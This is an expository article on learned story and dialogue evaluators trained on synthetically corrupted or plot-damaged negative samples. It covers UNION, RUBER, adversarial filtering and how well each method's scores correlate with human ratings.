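# Text evaluators trained on synthetic errors, and whether they measure quality

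## How these evaluators are trained and how their scores are checked

A text evaluator is a trained model that reads a piece of writing and returns a score meant to reflect its quality. Developers use evaluators to compare text generators, the models that write stories or conversational replies, without paying people to read every output. One family of evaluators learns from texts that nobody has rated. The good examples, called positive samples, are usually human writing. The bad ones, called negative samples, are mostly synthetic. A program makes them by repeating a sentence in a human story, shuffling the story's sentences or inserting a "not", or by attaching a reply to the wrong conversation. Much of the research on this family dates from 2020 to 2022 and concerns generators far weaker than today's. The main dispute is whether these evaluators measure quality or mainly detect the kinds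 of damage in their training data.

These evaluators address a weakness in older measures. BLEU, designed for machine translation, counts the short word sequences that a generated text shares with a human-written reference. This works tolerably when the input largely determines what a good output must contain, as a French sentence does for its English translation. A story prompt determines very little, and researchers call this the one-to-many problem because one input has many good outputs, most of which look nothing like the reference.

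In their paper on the story evaluator *UNION*, Guan and Huang (2020) give the example of a story that opens with Jack at a bar. In the human reference, Jack finds a phone on the floor and returns it to the owner's friends. In one generated version, he drinks too much, passes out and wakes up to find his money gone. This version is sensible but has a BLEU score of only 0.14, while a muddled one in which Jack "was going to get drunk and get drunk" scores 0.20.

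Dialogue has the same difficulty. In *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (2020), Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues point out that if someone mentions dancing and swimming and asks about your hobbies, you could answer that you paint or that you have no time for hobbies. In their tests, a version of BLEU based on word pairs separated relevant replies from randomly chosen ones 58% of the time with one reference and about 69% with four, where guessing would give 50%. Writing references is expensive, and even large collections have few per prompt. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) reports an average of 2.8 human stories per prompt in one widely used collection.

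A reference-free evaluator scores a text without comparing it to a reference text. Developers could train one on human ratings, but Tao, Mou and colleagues (2017), in their paper on the early dialogue evaluator *RUBER*, objected that this takes a massive number of rated replies. Synthetic negative samples don't need human raters, because the program that makes them also labels them.

### The training recipe

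The developer collects human texts and labels each one 1. A program then makes a matching set of negative samples, labeled 0, by applying corruption rules, which are fixed procedures for spoiling a text. Next, the developer trains a classifier to predict the label from the text alone. UNION's classifier is BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, plus an added layer that converts BERT's representation of a story into an estimated probability that the story's label is 1. To score a new story, the developer runs it through the classifier and treats this probability as a quality score.

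Training reduces a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. For a text with label $y$ and predicted probability $\hat{y}$, the loss is

$$L = -\,y \log \hat{y} \;-\; (1-y)\log(1-\hat{y}).$$

Only one of the two terms applies to each text. The loss is $-\log \hat{y}$ for a human text ($y = 1$) and $-\log(1-\hat{y})$ for a spoiled text ($y = 0$). In both cases it shrinks as the score $\hat{y}$ approaches the label $y$.

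In the human story from one of Guan and Huang's training pairs, Ken goes jogging on a cool morning, feels "good and energetic", decides to keep going longer than normal, and runs several miles out of his way. In the spoiled copy, the weather is "crisp and cool and cool" and Ken feels "bad and energetic". The sentence about the extra miles is also negated and moved ahead of his decision to keep jogging. Suppose an untrained classifier assigns 0.9 to the human story and 0.8 to the copy. With natural logarithms, the losses are about 0.11 and 1.61, so the copy accounts for nearly all of the loss to be reduced. Once the copy's score has fallen to 0.1, its loss is also about 0.11.

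The mathematics also shows what the score estimates. With equal numbers of positive and negative samples, which is how Guan and Huang trained UNION, the loss is lowest when the score of a text $x$ equals

$$\hat{y}(x) = \frac{p^{+}(x)}{p^{+}(x)+p^{-}(x)},$$

where $p^{+}(x)$ is the probability of drawing $x$ from the positive class and $p^{-}(x)$ the probability of drawing it from the negative class. Quality does not appear in this ratio. It enters only through the choice of negative samples. A flat, predictable story that people might write and no corruption rule would produce should have a score near 1, and a much better story has almost no room to score higher. A machine-written story is a harder case, since it comes from neither class. Its score depends on how the classifier extrapolates from human and spoiled texts to something that is neither, and the formula gives no guarantee about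 that.

### Shuffled documents, generated replies and random replies

Researchers were generating bad text automatically well before neural evaluators existed. In *Modeling Local Coherence*, Barzilay and Lapata (2005) tried to model how well each sentence of a document connects with the next. Their model recorded which people and things each sentence mentions and in what grammatical role, and learned to rank an original document above random permutations of its sentences. For training they used 100 news articles about natural disasters and 100 accident reports. They made 20 permutations of each document, which produced 2,000 ranked pairs per collection without human labelling.

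This task became known as the shuffle test. In *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021) credit the 2008 journal version of Barzilay and Lapata's work with introducing it, but that version describes permuted documents as already common in tests of sentence-ordering algorithms. Barzilay and Lapata report accuracies of 87% and 90% for their full model on the two collections. The method assumes that the original order is coherent and that a random order is less so. They admitted that shuffling only partly approximates real incoherence, and as a stricter test they had 177 volunteers rate the coherence of summaries written by people and by summarisation systems.

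Kannan and Vinyals (2017), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, instead took their negative samples from a generator, the model behind Smart Reply, a Google feature that suggests short answers to emails. They kept the generator fixed, replaced the human reply with its output in half of a set of email pairs, and trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell the two kinds of reply apart. The discriminator was right 62.5% of the time. It detected two known faults of the generator, replies of the wrong length and overuse of stock phrases such as "Thank you". But it relied too heavily on length, favouring long replies even when they were incoherent. Kannan and Vinyals had no evidence that a generator able to fool the discriminator would do better with human raters. Guan and Huang later used no generator output to train UNION, arguing that a discriminator easily overfits to particular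 data or the quirks of particular models.

RUBER draws its negative samples from human conversation. For each message and its true reply, Tao and colleagues picked another reply at random from their training set, nearly 1.5 million samples from the Chinese forum Douban. RUBER's reference-free part scores how well a reply fits the message. It does not use cross-entropy. If $s(q,r)$ is the score of the true reply $r$ to message $q$, and $r^{-}$ is the random reply, the loss is

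$$J = \max\{0,\; \Delta - s(q,r) + s(q,r^{-})\}.$$

The loss is zero when the true reply scores higher than the random one by at least the margin $\Delta$. With a margin of 0.5, scores of 0.9 for the true reply and 0.3 for the random one give no loss, while scores of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.3. The full RUBER score combines this part with a measure of similarity to a reference reply.

A randomly drawn reply could happen to fit the conversation, in which case labelling it irrelevant would be wrong. Sai and colleagues had annotators check 500 such replies in their English data, and the annotators judged 95% of them irrelevant, so the labels are mostly correct. Sai and colleagues also complain that random replies are too easy to reject, since they often have nothing to do with the conversation.

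### Three uses of the word "adversarial"

Researchers use the word "adversarial" for practices that have little in common. Some use it for text altered by a rule. Sai and colleagues, for instance, jumble the words of a good reply, reverse them, or keep only the nouns, and call the results "synthetically crafted adversarial" replies.

Elsewhere the word refers to hard negatives, which are negative samples that people write or select because evaluators tend to mistake them for good text. Sai and colleagues also use it in this sense in the same paper, where they asked annotators to write fluent replies that borrow words from the conversation but make no sense as an answer. In a conversation about doing push-ups, one such reply is to push up the window and look out. A program can also find hard negatives. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) describes SSREM, a successor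 to RUBER that uses information about the speaker to choose wrong replies with varying degrees of similarity to the right one. In adversarial filtering, a program repeatedly discards the negative samples that a classifier easily detects and replaces them with harder ones.

The remaining usage comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator and a discriminator train against each other. Kannan and Vinyals trained a discriminator but kept their generator fixed. *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2017) defines "adversarial success" as the share of cases in which a generator fools the evaluator, and notes that the figure depends on which evaluator is used. An evaluator that labels replies at random would label half of all machine replies as human, however bad they were. The paper therefore proposes checks with known answers. In one, the negative samples are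 real dialogues with the true reply replaced by the utterance that comes after it, and a perfect evaluator should catch every one.

### Correlation with human ratings

Researchers usually check an evaluator by collecting human ratings of some texts and computing how closely the scores follow them. Pearson correlation measures how nearly the two sets of numbers lie on a straight line. For scores $x_i$ and ratings $y_i$ with means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, it is

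$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \,\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}.$$

A Pearson correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, 0 means there is no linear relation, and −1 means the points lie exactly on a falling line. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it depends only on how closely the evaluator's ordering of the texts matches the raters'. Suppose four stories have human ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and evaluator scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.99. The Spearman correlation is 1 because the two orders match, but the Pearson correlation is about 0.79 because the scores do not rise evenly. The difference matters for classifiers because most of their scores can fall near 0 or 1.

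Point-biserial correlation is Pearson correlation where one variable takes only two values. Sai and colleagues used it to compare evaluator scores with labels of 1 for relevant replies and 0 for irrelevant ones. A high correlation means the evaluator separates relevant replies from irrelevant ones, but it doesn't show whether the evaluator can rank two relevant replies.

In the RUBER experiments, nine volunteers rated replies as 0, 1 or 2. On replies from a neural generator, the scorer trained on random replies had a Pearson correlation of 0.41 with the ratings, while the most demanding version of BLEU, which counts matches of up to four words, had −0.06. The average correlation between volunteers was only 0.47, so the scorer agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with one another.

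The choice of texts also affects what a correlation measures. A pooled correlation combines texts from several generators, so an evaluator can achieve a high correlation just by telling strong generators from weak ones. A within-generator correlation uses texts from only one generator and tests whether the evaluator can tell that generator's better outputs from its worse ones.

Human ratings also carry assumptions. For *OpenMEVA*, a benchmark for story evaluators, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) collected ratings for 2,000 stories from five generators. Each worker saw seven stories with the same opening or prompt: five by machines, one by a person and one that a program had spoiled. Workers gave each story up to five points, taking points off for repetitive plots, unrelated events, conflicting logic and chaotic scenes. The researchers discarded all seven of a worker's ratings if the human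 story got fewer than four points or the spoiled one more than two. This removed about 39% of the assignments for short stories and 75% for long ones. This filter catches careless workers, but it also discards ratings from workers who honestly disliked the human story. The remaining ratings therefore favour the premise on which the evaluators are trained, that human text is good and spoiled text is bad. The point system also directs workers' attention to errors more than to merit.

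### ROCStories and WritingPrompts

Two collections supply most of the human stories in this research. One is ROCStories, which Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016) created in *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* by paying online workers to write five-sentence stories about everyday life. The first release had about 50,000 stories. The version that Guan and Huang used has 98,161, averaging 49 words each. The researchers asked for realistic stories with a clear beginning and end and nothing irrelevant in between. In one example of a good story, a family loves its beach house, a hurricane washes the house away, and the family laments the loss every summer.

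When Mostafazadeh and colleagues collected ROCStories, they wanted logically connected events and said they were not concerned with how entertaining the stories were. An evaluator that takes ROCStories as its standard of good writing therefore has little chance to learn what makes a story worth reading. In *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?*, Yang and Jin (2024) list interestingness, character development, empathy and surprise among the qualities that people judge in stories, and note that these are more subjective than most of the other criteria.

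The collection suits shuffling because most of its stories have one order that readers recognise as right. Mostafazadeh and colleagues gave workers 50 randomly chosen stories with the sentences out of order, five workers to a story, and they restored the original order exactly in 82% of attempts. For 50 stories by the most reliable writers, the figure was 95%. The failed attempts suggest that some stories would still make sense after a small rearrangement.

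WritingPrompts contains 303,358 stories that Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) collected for *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* from a Reddit forum where users post premises and others write stories in response. The stories average 734 words and vary widely in subject and style. Fan and colleagues removed stories under 30 words, along with automated and deleted posts, and they mention many rare words and misspellings. They did not select for quality, so a positive label means only that a person wrote the text. Researchers who study evaluators tend to use only the openings of these stories. Guan and Huang kept about 200 words of each, partly because human raters had trouble agreeing about long stories, and OpenMEVA keeps about 250. Results on WritingPrompts are therefore little evidence of whether an evaluator can follow a plot to its end.

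The main disagreement over these evaluators is about which negative examples to train them on, and whether to use any at all. One view, which UNION represents, is that it is enough to take human-written stories and add the kinds of errors generators are known to make. Another is that simple corruption rules produce errors unlike any a generator makes, so negative examples must resemble generators' real failures. A third is that an evaluator should learn from readers' preferences between texts, because a story can be free of errors and still be poor.

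## The first view: copy known errors into human-written stories

UNION is based on the observation that generators of around 2020 failed in a few recognisable ways. If a program can reproduce those failures in human stories, a developer can train an evaluator to detect them without generator output or human ratings. Guan and Huang defend this method largely by pointing out problems with the two obvious alternatives.

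### Objections to generator output and human ratings

A developer could use a generator's own stories as negative samples, much as Kannan and Vinyals did with email replies. Guan and Huang object that such an evaluator may overfit to particular generators, because the quality of generated text varies so much between them.

The other option is to pay people for ratings. For OpenMEVA, Guan and colleagues paid each worker $0.05 to rate a short story and $0.10 to rate a long one, and collected five valid ratings per story. UNION's training data for ROCStories contain 88,344 human stories and as many corrupted copies. At OpenMEVA's prices, five ratings for each corrupted copy would cost about $22,000 for ROCStories and about $136,000 for the 272,600 copies in the WritingPrompts data. A script produces the copies and their labels almost for free, and training takes one or two days, according to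 the instructions Guan and Huang published with their code.

These sums overstate the saving, because an evaluator can learn from far fewer ratings. *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) describes an evaluator that compares a sentence with a human-written reference and predicts the rating people would give it. After training on about 6.5 million synthetic sentence pairs, it needs only a few thousand human ratings.

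A more serious objection is that ratings go out of date, which Sellam and colleagues call quality drift. As generators improve, an evaluator trained on ratings from 2015 may fail to separate the best systems of 2019. Kannan and Vinyals similarly expected an evaluator trained on annotated dialogues to do poorly on text unlike its training data. They also expected researchers to overfit to it as they discovered its weaknesses.

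Guan and Huang argue that UNION should cope better with such changes because its training uses neither generator output nor ratings. This is only partly convincing, because the corruption rules can go out of date too. Guan and Huang chose them after reading the output of particular generators. Adding a rule takes less work than collecting thousands of new ratings, but someone first has to notice the new error and find a way to program it.

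### The error count

To decide which errors to imitate, Guan and Huang analysed 381 unreasonable stories written by generators trained on ROCStories. They distinguished four types of error. Repeated plots say much the same thing again. Poor coherence means the main plot is reasonable but contains unrelated things or events. Conflicting logic means causes or the order of events are wrong. Chaotic scenes are hard to understand or combine several of the other errors.

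Seven annotators then labelled each story. They found conflicting logic in 67.5% of the stories, poor coherence in 56.2%, chaotic scenes in 50.4% and repeated plots in 44.1%. Only 12.9% had another kind of error. About three quarters of the stories had more than one type of error, so Guan and Huang applied several corruption rules to the same story.

The count of stories with several types of error may include some with only one fault that annotators classified differently. In the data that Guan and Huang released, each annotator gives a story a single code, such as "repeated plots" or "conflicting logic", so a story could have several types of error only if its annotators chose different codes. When Guan and Huang required at least three of the seven annotators to name the same error, only 61 stories qualified for conflicting logic, 38 for poor coherence, 24 for repeated plots and 23 for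 chaotic scenes. That is at most 146 of the 381 stories that the annotators agreed were bad.

### The four corruption rules

The earlier example about Ken's morning jog shows what each rule does.

Repetition imitates the loops that generators of the period often produced. The program either repeats one to four consecutive words or repeats a whole sentence and deletes the next one, so the number of sentences stays the same. In Ken's story, it repeats two words in the description of the weather, producing "crisp and cool and cool".

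Substitution is meant to make a story less coherent. The program replaces 15% of the story's keywords, or swaps a whole sentence for one from another story. Keywords are words that appear in ConceptNet, a database of common-sense relations between concepts. The program replaces a keyword with its opposite if ConceptNet lists one, and otherwise with a random keyword of the same part of speech. Here "good" becomes "bad", so Ken feels "bad and energetic".

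Reordering shuffles the sentences to make the story's logic inconsistent. In Ken's story, the last two sentences swap places, so he covers the extra miles before he decides to keep jogging. This change alone does little damage, since a reader could easily take the decision as an explanation of the extra miles.

Negation alteration is also meant to produce conflicting logic. The program adds or removes a "not" and adjusts the verb, so "went" becomes "did not go". In the altered story, Ken skips the extra miles and then decides to jog longer than normal.

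Ken's story is unusual in showing all four rules at once. For each story, the program draws the number of rules to apply, which is one (50% probability), two (20%), three (20%) or four (10%). It then draws the rules without repeats. The first draw follows the odds in the table below, and after each draw the program rescales the odds of the remaining rules. The table's last column follows from these two steps.

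| Corruption rule | Error it imitates | Odds in the first draw | Share of corrupted stories that contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Repeated plots | 10% | 29% |
| Substitution | Poor coherence | 30% | 55% |
| Reordering | Conflicting logic | 40% | 63% |
| Negation alteration | Conflicting logic | 20% | 44% |

The first rule drawn has a 60% chance of being one of the two for conflicting logic, consistent with its being the most common error. No rule is specific to chaotic scenes, but combinations of rules can produce them.

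Reordering, the most frequent rule, sometimes produces wrong labels. Guan and Huang give the example of a volunteer firefighter who "had to go through a lot of training" and "took a first responder's course". These sentences make sense in either order, yet the program labels the reordered story 0. Guan and Huang suggest that such samples may lead UNION to reject some reasonable stories.

Similar damage had already proved useful for training generators. *A Knowledge-Enhanced Pretraining Model for Commonsense Story Generation* (2020) trained a generator to distinguish real stories from copies with shuffled, replaced or repeated sentences, alongside its usual training on human stories. It found that this extra task made the generator's stories more logical and coherent. This is some evidence that rule-made errors teach a model about coherence, at least for the generators of the time.

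### Classification and restoration

UNION learns the classification task described earlier and, at the same time, learns to restore the original text. BERT produces a vector, or list of numbers, for each word in its input. A second added layer uses each vector to predict the original word at that position.

Let $q_i$ be the probability that this layer gives to the original word at position $i$. For a story of $m$ words, the restoration loss is the average of $-\log q_i$ over all positions:

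$$L^{R} = \frac{-\log q_1 - \log q_2 - \cdots - \log q_m}{m}.$$

Suppose the restoration layer reaches "bad" in Ken's story. If it gives the original word "good" a probability of 0.2, the position adds 1.61 to the sum. If it gives "good" a probability of 0.8, the position adds 0.22. For an uncorrupted story, the correct output is a copy of the input.

The full loss over $N$ training stories combines both tasks:

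$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(L^{C}_n + \lambda L^{R}_n\right), \qquad \lambda = 0.1.$$

Here $L^{C}_n$ is the cross-entropy loss for classifying story $n$. The restoration loss has a weight of 0.1, so a restoration loss of 2 counts as much as a classification loss of 0.2, and classification remains the main task. The label 0 indicates only that something in Ken's story is wrong, while the restoration target also identifies the words that changed and what they replaced.

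UNION edits text poorly, however, because its restoration layer predicts one word for each position, and an inserted phrase shifts every word after it. Once the program has added "and cool", the layer must predict each later word two places before where it now appears. Guan and Huang report that UNION corrected "real hard" to "really hard". But when a story contained "we had a great time" twice, UNION kept the first copy and reduced the second to "we" and stray full stops. Such mistakes matter little in use, because the score comes only from the classification layer.

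### The main test

Guan and Huang tested UNION on 600 stories from four generators, including GPT-2 and the one trained to recognise spoiled stories. For 400 of the stories, the generators were trained on ROCStories, and for the other 200, on WritingPrompts. Seven workers marked each story as reasonable (1) or unreasonable (0), and their average mark was the human rating. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each evaluator's scores and these ratings.

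| Evaluator | Training | ROCStories | WritingPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNION | Human and corrupted stories | 0.369 | 0.366 |
| UNION without restoration | Human and corrupted stories | 0.310 | 0.329 |
| Perplexity under GPT-2 | Ordinary text | 0.246 | −0.071 |
| BLEURT | Synthetic sentence pairs, then ratings | 0.231 | 0.223 |
| RUBER's reference-free part, using BERT | Human stories and random continuations | 0.148 | 0.161 |
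| Discriminator | Human and generated stories | 0.041 | 0.063 |
| BLEU | None | 0.030 | 0.121 |

UNION had the highest correlation on both collections. With 400 stories, the 95% confidence interval around 0.369 runs from about 0.28 to 0.45, so the correlation is clearly above zero but not precisely known. The restoration task added 0.06 on ROCStories and 0.04 on WritingPrompts. These gains are small for test sets of this size, but they are more credible because both are positive. In the larger OpenMEVA test a year later, Guan and colleagues obtained similar correlations for UNION, 0.41 and 0.33.

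Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and Guan and Huang reversed its sign so that more predictable text scores higher. On ROCStories this measure did slightly better than BLEURT. It failed on WritingPrompts, where the longer generated stories contained more repetition. Repeated text is easy to predict, so stories scored higher for the fault that UNION's repetition rule targets.

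UNION outperformed BLEURT, but the comparison between synthetic errors and human ratings was uneven. Guan and Huang gave BLEURT 400 rated stories for ROCStories and 200 for WritingPrompts, with a tenth of each held back for validation, whereas Sellam and colleagues had designed it for a few thousand ratings. BLEURT also scores a text by comparing it with a reference, which is a disadvantage when a prompt has many good continuations. Its earlier training also relied on synthetic data, made by altering Wikipedia sentences. Corrupted stories were therefore more useful than a few hundred ratings added to a model built for comparing sentences, but the test did not compare UNION with a reference-free evaluator trained on thousands of rated stories.

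The instructions for raters probably helped UNION as well. Guan and Huang asked raters to judge overall quality, "especially in terms of the logicality", and listed the same four types of error that they had used to design the rules. One example of an unreasonable story was a spoiled version of a jogging story, with repeated text, "bad and energetic" and the added "not". Raters who followed these instructions would look for much the same faults that UNION had learned to detect. The correlations are therefore better evidence that UNION detects those faults than that it recognises good storytelling.

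### Choosing between two stories

UNION's correlation of 0.37 is higher than those of the other evaluators, but it is still weak for judging single stories. A straight-line prediction from UNION's scores would account for about 14% of the variation in the ratings (0.37² ≈ 0.14).

For someone choosing between two stories, it is more useful to know how often UNION would prefer the one that people rated higher. Guessing would be right half the time. If scores and ratings followed a joint normal distribution, a Pearson correlation of $r$ would give the probability

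$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi},$$

which is about 62% for $r = 0.369$.

This is an approximation, since the ratings take only eight values and many of UNION's scores are probably close to 0 or 1. Kendall correlation avoids the assumption by comparing stories in pairs. Without ties, it equals the share of pairs that have the same order by score and by rating, minus the share that have opposite orders. UNION's Kendall correlation on ROCStories was 0.339. If $c$ is the share of pairs in the same order, then $c - (1-c) = 0.339$, so $c$ is about 67%. Both calculations suggest UNION would pick the better-rated story between six and seven times out of ten.

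That is an average over easy and difficult pairs. UNION correctly gave 0.00 to a story in which a couple goes to the mall and "we had a great time" appears twice in a row, which all seven raters called unreasonable. But Guan and Huang also list cases in which it was badly wrong. In one story, a woman making coffee leaves the lid off the pot, burns herself and becomes more careful. Six of the seven raters found it reasonable, yet UNION scored it 0.00. In another, a well-off lawyer with no college degree is upset that people are disappointed with her and decides to major in philosophy. Only one rater found it reasonable, yet UNION scored it 1.00. Anyone who used UNION to choose between these two stories would pick the wrong one, and the extreme scores would not show that the choice was doubtful.

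UNION may be more useful for comparing generators than for choosing between individual stories. A developer can average its scores over hundreds of stories from each generator, and many of the scoring errors will cancel out. Averaging will not remove any consistent bias towards one generator's style.

### Why the discriminator failed

The discriminator in this test was also built on BERT and trained on the same human stories as UNION, but its negative samples were stories from the four generators in the test instead of corrupted copies. Its scores had almost no correlation with the ratings, even though training on those generators' stories should have helped it score new ones.

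The labels explain much of this result. During training, every generated story had the label 0, whether it was sensible or nonsense. A discriminator that learned this task perfectly would score every test story close to 0, because generators wrote all of them. Any remaining differences would depend on how easily it could recognise a story as machine-written, which may have little to do with the story's quality. UNION's negative samples also all have the label 0, but the program has damaged each of them, so the label matches quality more closely.

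Guan and Huang had warned about overfitting to particular generators, but training and testing used the same generators here, so a change of generator cannot explain the failure. The problem was that machine-written stories are not necessarily bad. The result still supports UNION's approach, because it shows that a large supply of real generator output is of little use if the labels do not distinguish good stories from poor ones.

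In *Judge the Judges*, the study Guan and Huang cite for their warning, Gârbacea, Carton and colleagues (2019) found the same problem. They trained seven classifiers to separate real Amazon reviews from the pooled output of 12 generators, and asked 900 crowd workers to label reviews as real or fake. Four of the classifiers were better than people at spotting individual fakes. But when the generators were ranked by how often their reviews passed as real, none of the classifiers' rankings correlated positively with the human ranking. For example, the generators built on adversarial training fooled the classifiers most often, while people tended to recognise their reviews as fake.

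Gârbacea and colleagues link the disagreement to how varied each generator's reviews were. Because the classifiers had learned from thousands of examples, they easily caught generators whose reviews were all much alike. A person reading a single review cannot notice this similarity, and the least varied generators fooled people most. The workers judged whether a review looked real, not whether it was well written, so the study is only indirect evidence about quality.

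Neither experiment rules out using generator output as negative samples, because both discriminators learned from everything the generators wrote, good or bad. A developer could instead use only stories in which a generator clearly fails, either by selecting them or by provoking the failures. Those negative samples would contain errors that generators make, including some that Guan and Huang's four rules cannot produce.

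## The second view: make negative samples resemble the real failures of generators

Researchers who hold this view agree that an evaluator can learn from synthetic errors, but they think corruption rules produce the wrong ones. A rule edits a finished text without regard to the surrounding sentences, so the damage is often abrupt, such as a stray "not" or a sentence about an unrelated person. A generator chooses each word based on the words before it, so its failed texts are often grammatical and roughly on topic but make no sense as a whole. An evaluator trained on abrupt damage can reduce its loss by learning to spot the edits, which may be of little use for judging unedited text.

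*Plot-guided Adversarial Example Construction for Evaluating Open-domain Story Generation* (Ghazarian, Liu and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem in terms of a decision boundary, the line a classifier draws between good and bad texts. Negative samples far from the boundary are easy to classify and give little information about where it should be. An evaluator trained only on human and edited stories must also extrapolate to score machine-written ones, and including negative samples written by a generator would reduce this extrapolation.

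Negation, like reordering, can leave a text undamaged. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025), which tests language models on human stories edited to contain plot holes, argues that negating a random statement doesn't reliably create one. If a story mentions in passing that a café was not busy, removing the "not" usually leaves the plot intact.

Since ordinary generator output includes good text, the methods below make a generator fail on purpose.

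### Damaging the plot before writing the story

In one human-written story, Jenny likes fresh fish and goes fishing with worms, a pole and a chair. She catches nothing all day and goes home disappointed. UNION's rules replace her decision to go fishing with a sentence about Jim's workout program, turn the chair into "a relaxer" and make Jenny "unpack" when she should pack. In Ghazarian and colleagues' version, Jenny is out of fish and Tasha offers to buy her some at the store. Jenny then brings her worms and a chair and decides "to play with them". She lies down on the chair, gets wet and goes home disappointed. This reads more smoothly than UNION's version and stays closer to the subject, but its events don't follow from one another.

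To make such stories, the researchers reduce each human story to a plot. For ROCStories, this is a few keywords per sentence, such as "brought worms chair". For WritingPrompts, it consists of verbs and the people or things involved in each action. The researchers then train BART, a language model that turns one text into another, to write stories from plots. They use 70% of the human stories for this training and reserve the rest for the evaluators. A program then damages the plots of the reserved stories, and BART writes a new story from each damaged plot.

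The program applies two to four of the following manipulations to a plot:

- Reordering puts events in an illogical order. A model of everyday knowledge called COMET predicts, for example, that working leads to getting paid. The program reverses the two events and may link them with a word such as "then" or "later".
- Contradiction uses ConceptNet to find a word that conflicts with one in the plot and places the two side by side.
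- Repetition copies parts of the plot to other positions, so that the story returns to them. UNION's rule repeats words or sentences only next to the original.
- Substitution replaces part of the plot with unrelated material, which BART then tries to fit into the story.

BART doesn't always introduce the intended error. In a story about a man whose car runs out of gas, the program placed the invented word "unsuddenly" before "suddenly" to create a contradiction. BART generated "suddenly, suddenly, billy's car was out of gas", which is repetitive but not contradictory. In another story, substitution produced a sentence in which Billy's grandfather "had just loved to recall a car recall he didn't want to recall". So some of these stories are as easy to reject as anything a corruption rule produces.

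### Adversarial filtering

To remove the easy cases, Ghazarian and colleagues had BART write six stories from damaged plots for each human story and kept the three that were hardest to tell from human writing. They selected these by adversarial filtering, which Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) had introduced for *SWAG*, a multiple-choice test in which a model reads the start of a video caption and must choose the ending that describes what happens next. Zellers and colleagues used the filtering to keep models from finding the right answer through length or word choice alone.

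For each caption, a language model wrote 1,023 wrong endings, from which the program drew an initial set of nine. It then repeated these steps:

1. Split the captions at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train a classifier on the training part to separate true endings from generated ones.
3. For each caption in the test part, find the easy endings, meaning those that the classifier scores below the true one.
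4. Replace two easy endings with unused ones that have higher scores.

If $f$ is the classifier's score, $x^{+}$ the true ending and $x^{-}_{j}$ a generated one, then $x^{-}_{j}$ is easy when

$$f(x^{+}) > f(x^{-}_{j}),$$

and its replacement $x^{-}_{k}$ must satisfy $f(x^{-}_{k}) > f(x^{-}_{j})$. Suppose the true ending scores 0.7 and two generated endings score 0.1 and 0.8. The program leaves the 0.8 ending alone and replaces the 0.1 ending with, say, one that scores 0.6. The new ending is still easy by this definition, but less so.

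The classifier has to be retrained in every round because it may learn new cues once the old ones are gone. Zellers and colleagues eventually combined four classifiers that used different aspects of style, including sentence length, predictability and common words. Their combined accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance.

A generated text can also be hard to reject because it is good. Crowd workers rated a third of the SWAG endings that survived filtering as likely. Zellers and colleagues used these ratings to remove or relabel good endings, and *HellaSwag* (2019), a harder successor to SWAG, kept a human check for the same reason. Ghazarian and colleagues describe no such check for their stories. The damaged plots make a good story less likely, but if BART repairs the damage, filtering will tend to keep the story and label it 0. The filter also has only six candidates per story to choose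 from, far fewer than in SWAG.

### Better negative samples or a better classifier?

Ghazarian and colleagues trained the same classifier on several sets of negative samples, using RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, for ROCStories and Longformer, which can read longer texts, for WritingPrompts. They also retrained UNION's model, which is BERT with a restoration task, and SentAvg, an older and weaker classifier that averages its representations of a story's sentences. Five people rated the plausibility of each test story from 0 to 5. The table gives Spearman correlations with these ratings.

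| Classifier | Negative samples | ROCStories | WritingPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa or Longformer | Random sentences swapped in | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| RoBERTa or Longformer | Keywords replaced | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| RoBERTa or Longformer | All of UNION's rules | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| RoBERTa or Longformer | Damaged plots | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| RoBERTa or Longformer | Damaged plots, filtered | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| UNION's own model | All of UNION's rules | 0.22 | 0.19 |
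| SentAvg | All of UNION's rules | 0.11 | −0.22 |
| SentAvg | Damaged plots | 0.24 | 0.22 |

On ROCStories, changing the classifier raised the correlation more than changing the negative samples. Keeping UNION's rules but replacing its model with RoBERTa, a better language model, raised the correlation by 0.24. Replacing the rules with filtered plot damage added another 0.10. On WritingPrompts, the two changes added 0.30 and 0.25. Comparing only the published evaluators, which scored 0.22 and 0.56 on ROCStories, would therefore overstate the benefit of the new negative samples.

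The SentAvg results show that the negative samples also mattered independently, since training on damaged plots improved even a weak classifier. But SentAvg trained on damaged plots still did much worse than RoBERTa or Longformer trained on UNION's rules. Ghazarian and colleagues did not train UNION's model on damaged plots, so their results don't show whether its restoration task would have helped with those samples.

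UNION's low scores in this comparison may also be due to the experimental setup. Guan and Huang had measured Spearman correlations of 0.46 and 0.45 for UNION on their own stories. Ghazarian and colleagues used different stories and raters, and retrained the model on roughly a quarter as many ROCStories.

The gain from filtering is hard to interpret for another reason. The filtered ROCStories set has 94,200 training texts instead of 47,100, because each human story now comes with three negative samples instead of one. The number of human stories stayed the same while the number of negative samples tripled. The new balance should not affect Spearman correlation by itself. With three negative samples for each positive one, the ideal score becomes

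$$\hat{y}(x) = \frac{p^{+}(x)}{p^{+}(x)+3p^{-}(x)},$$

which is lower than before but puts all texts in the same order. The additional variety could well help, though. A fair test would compare the three hardest stories with three picked at random from the six, and Ghazarian and colleagues do not report one.

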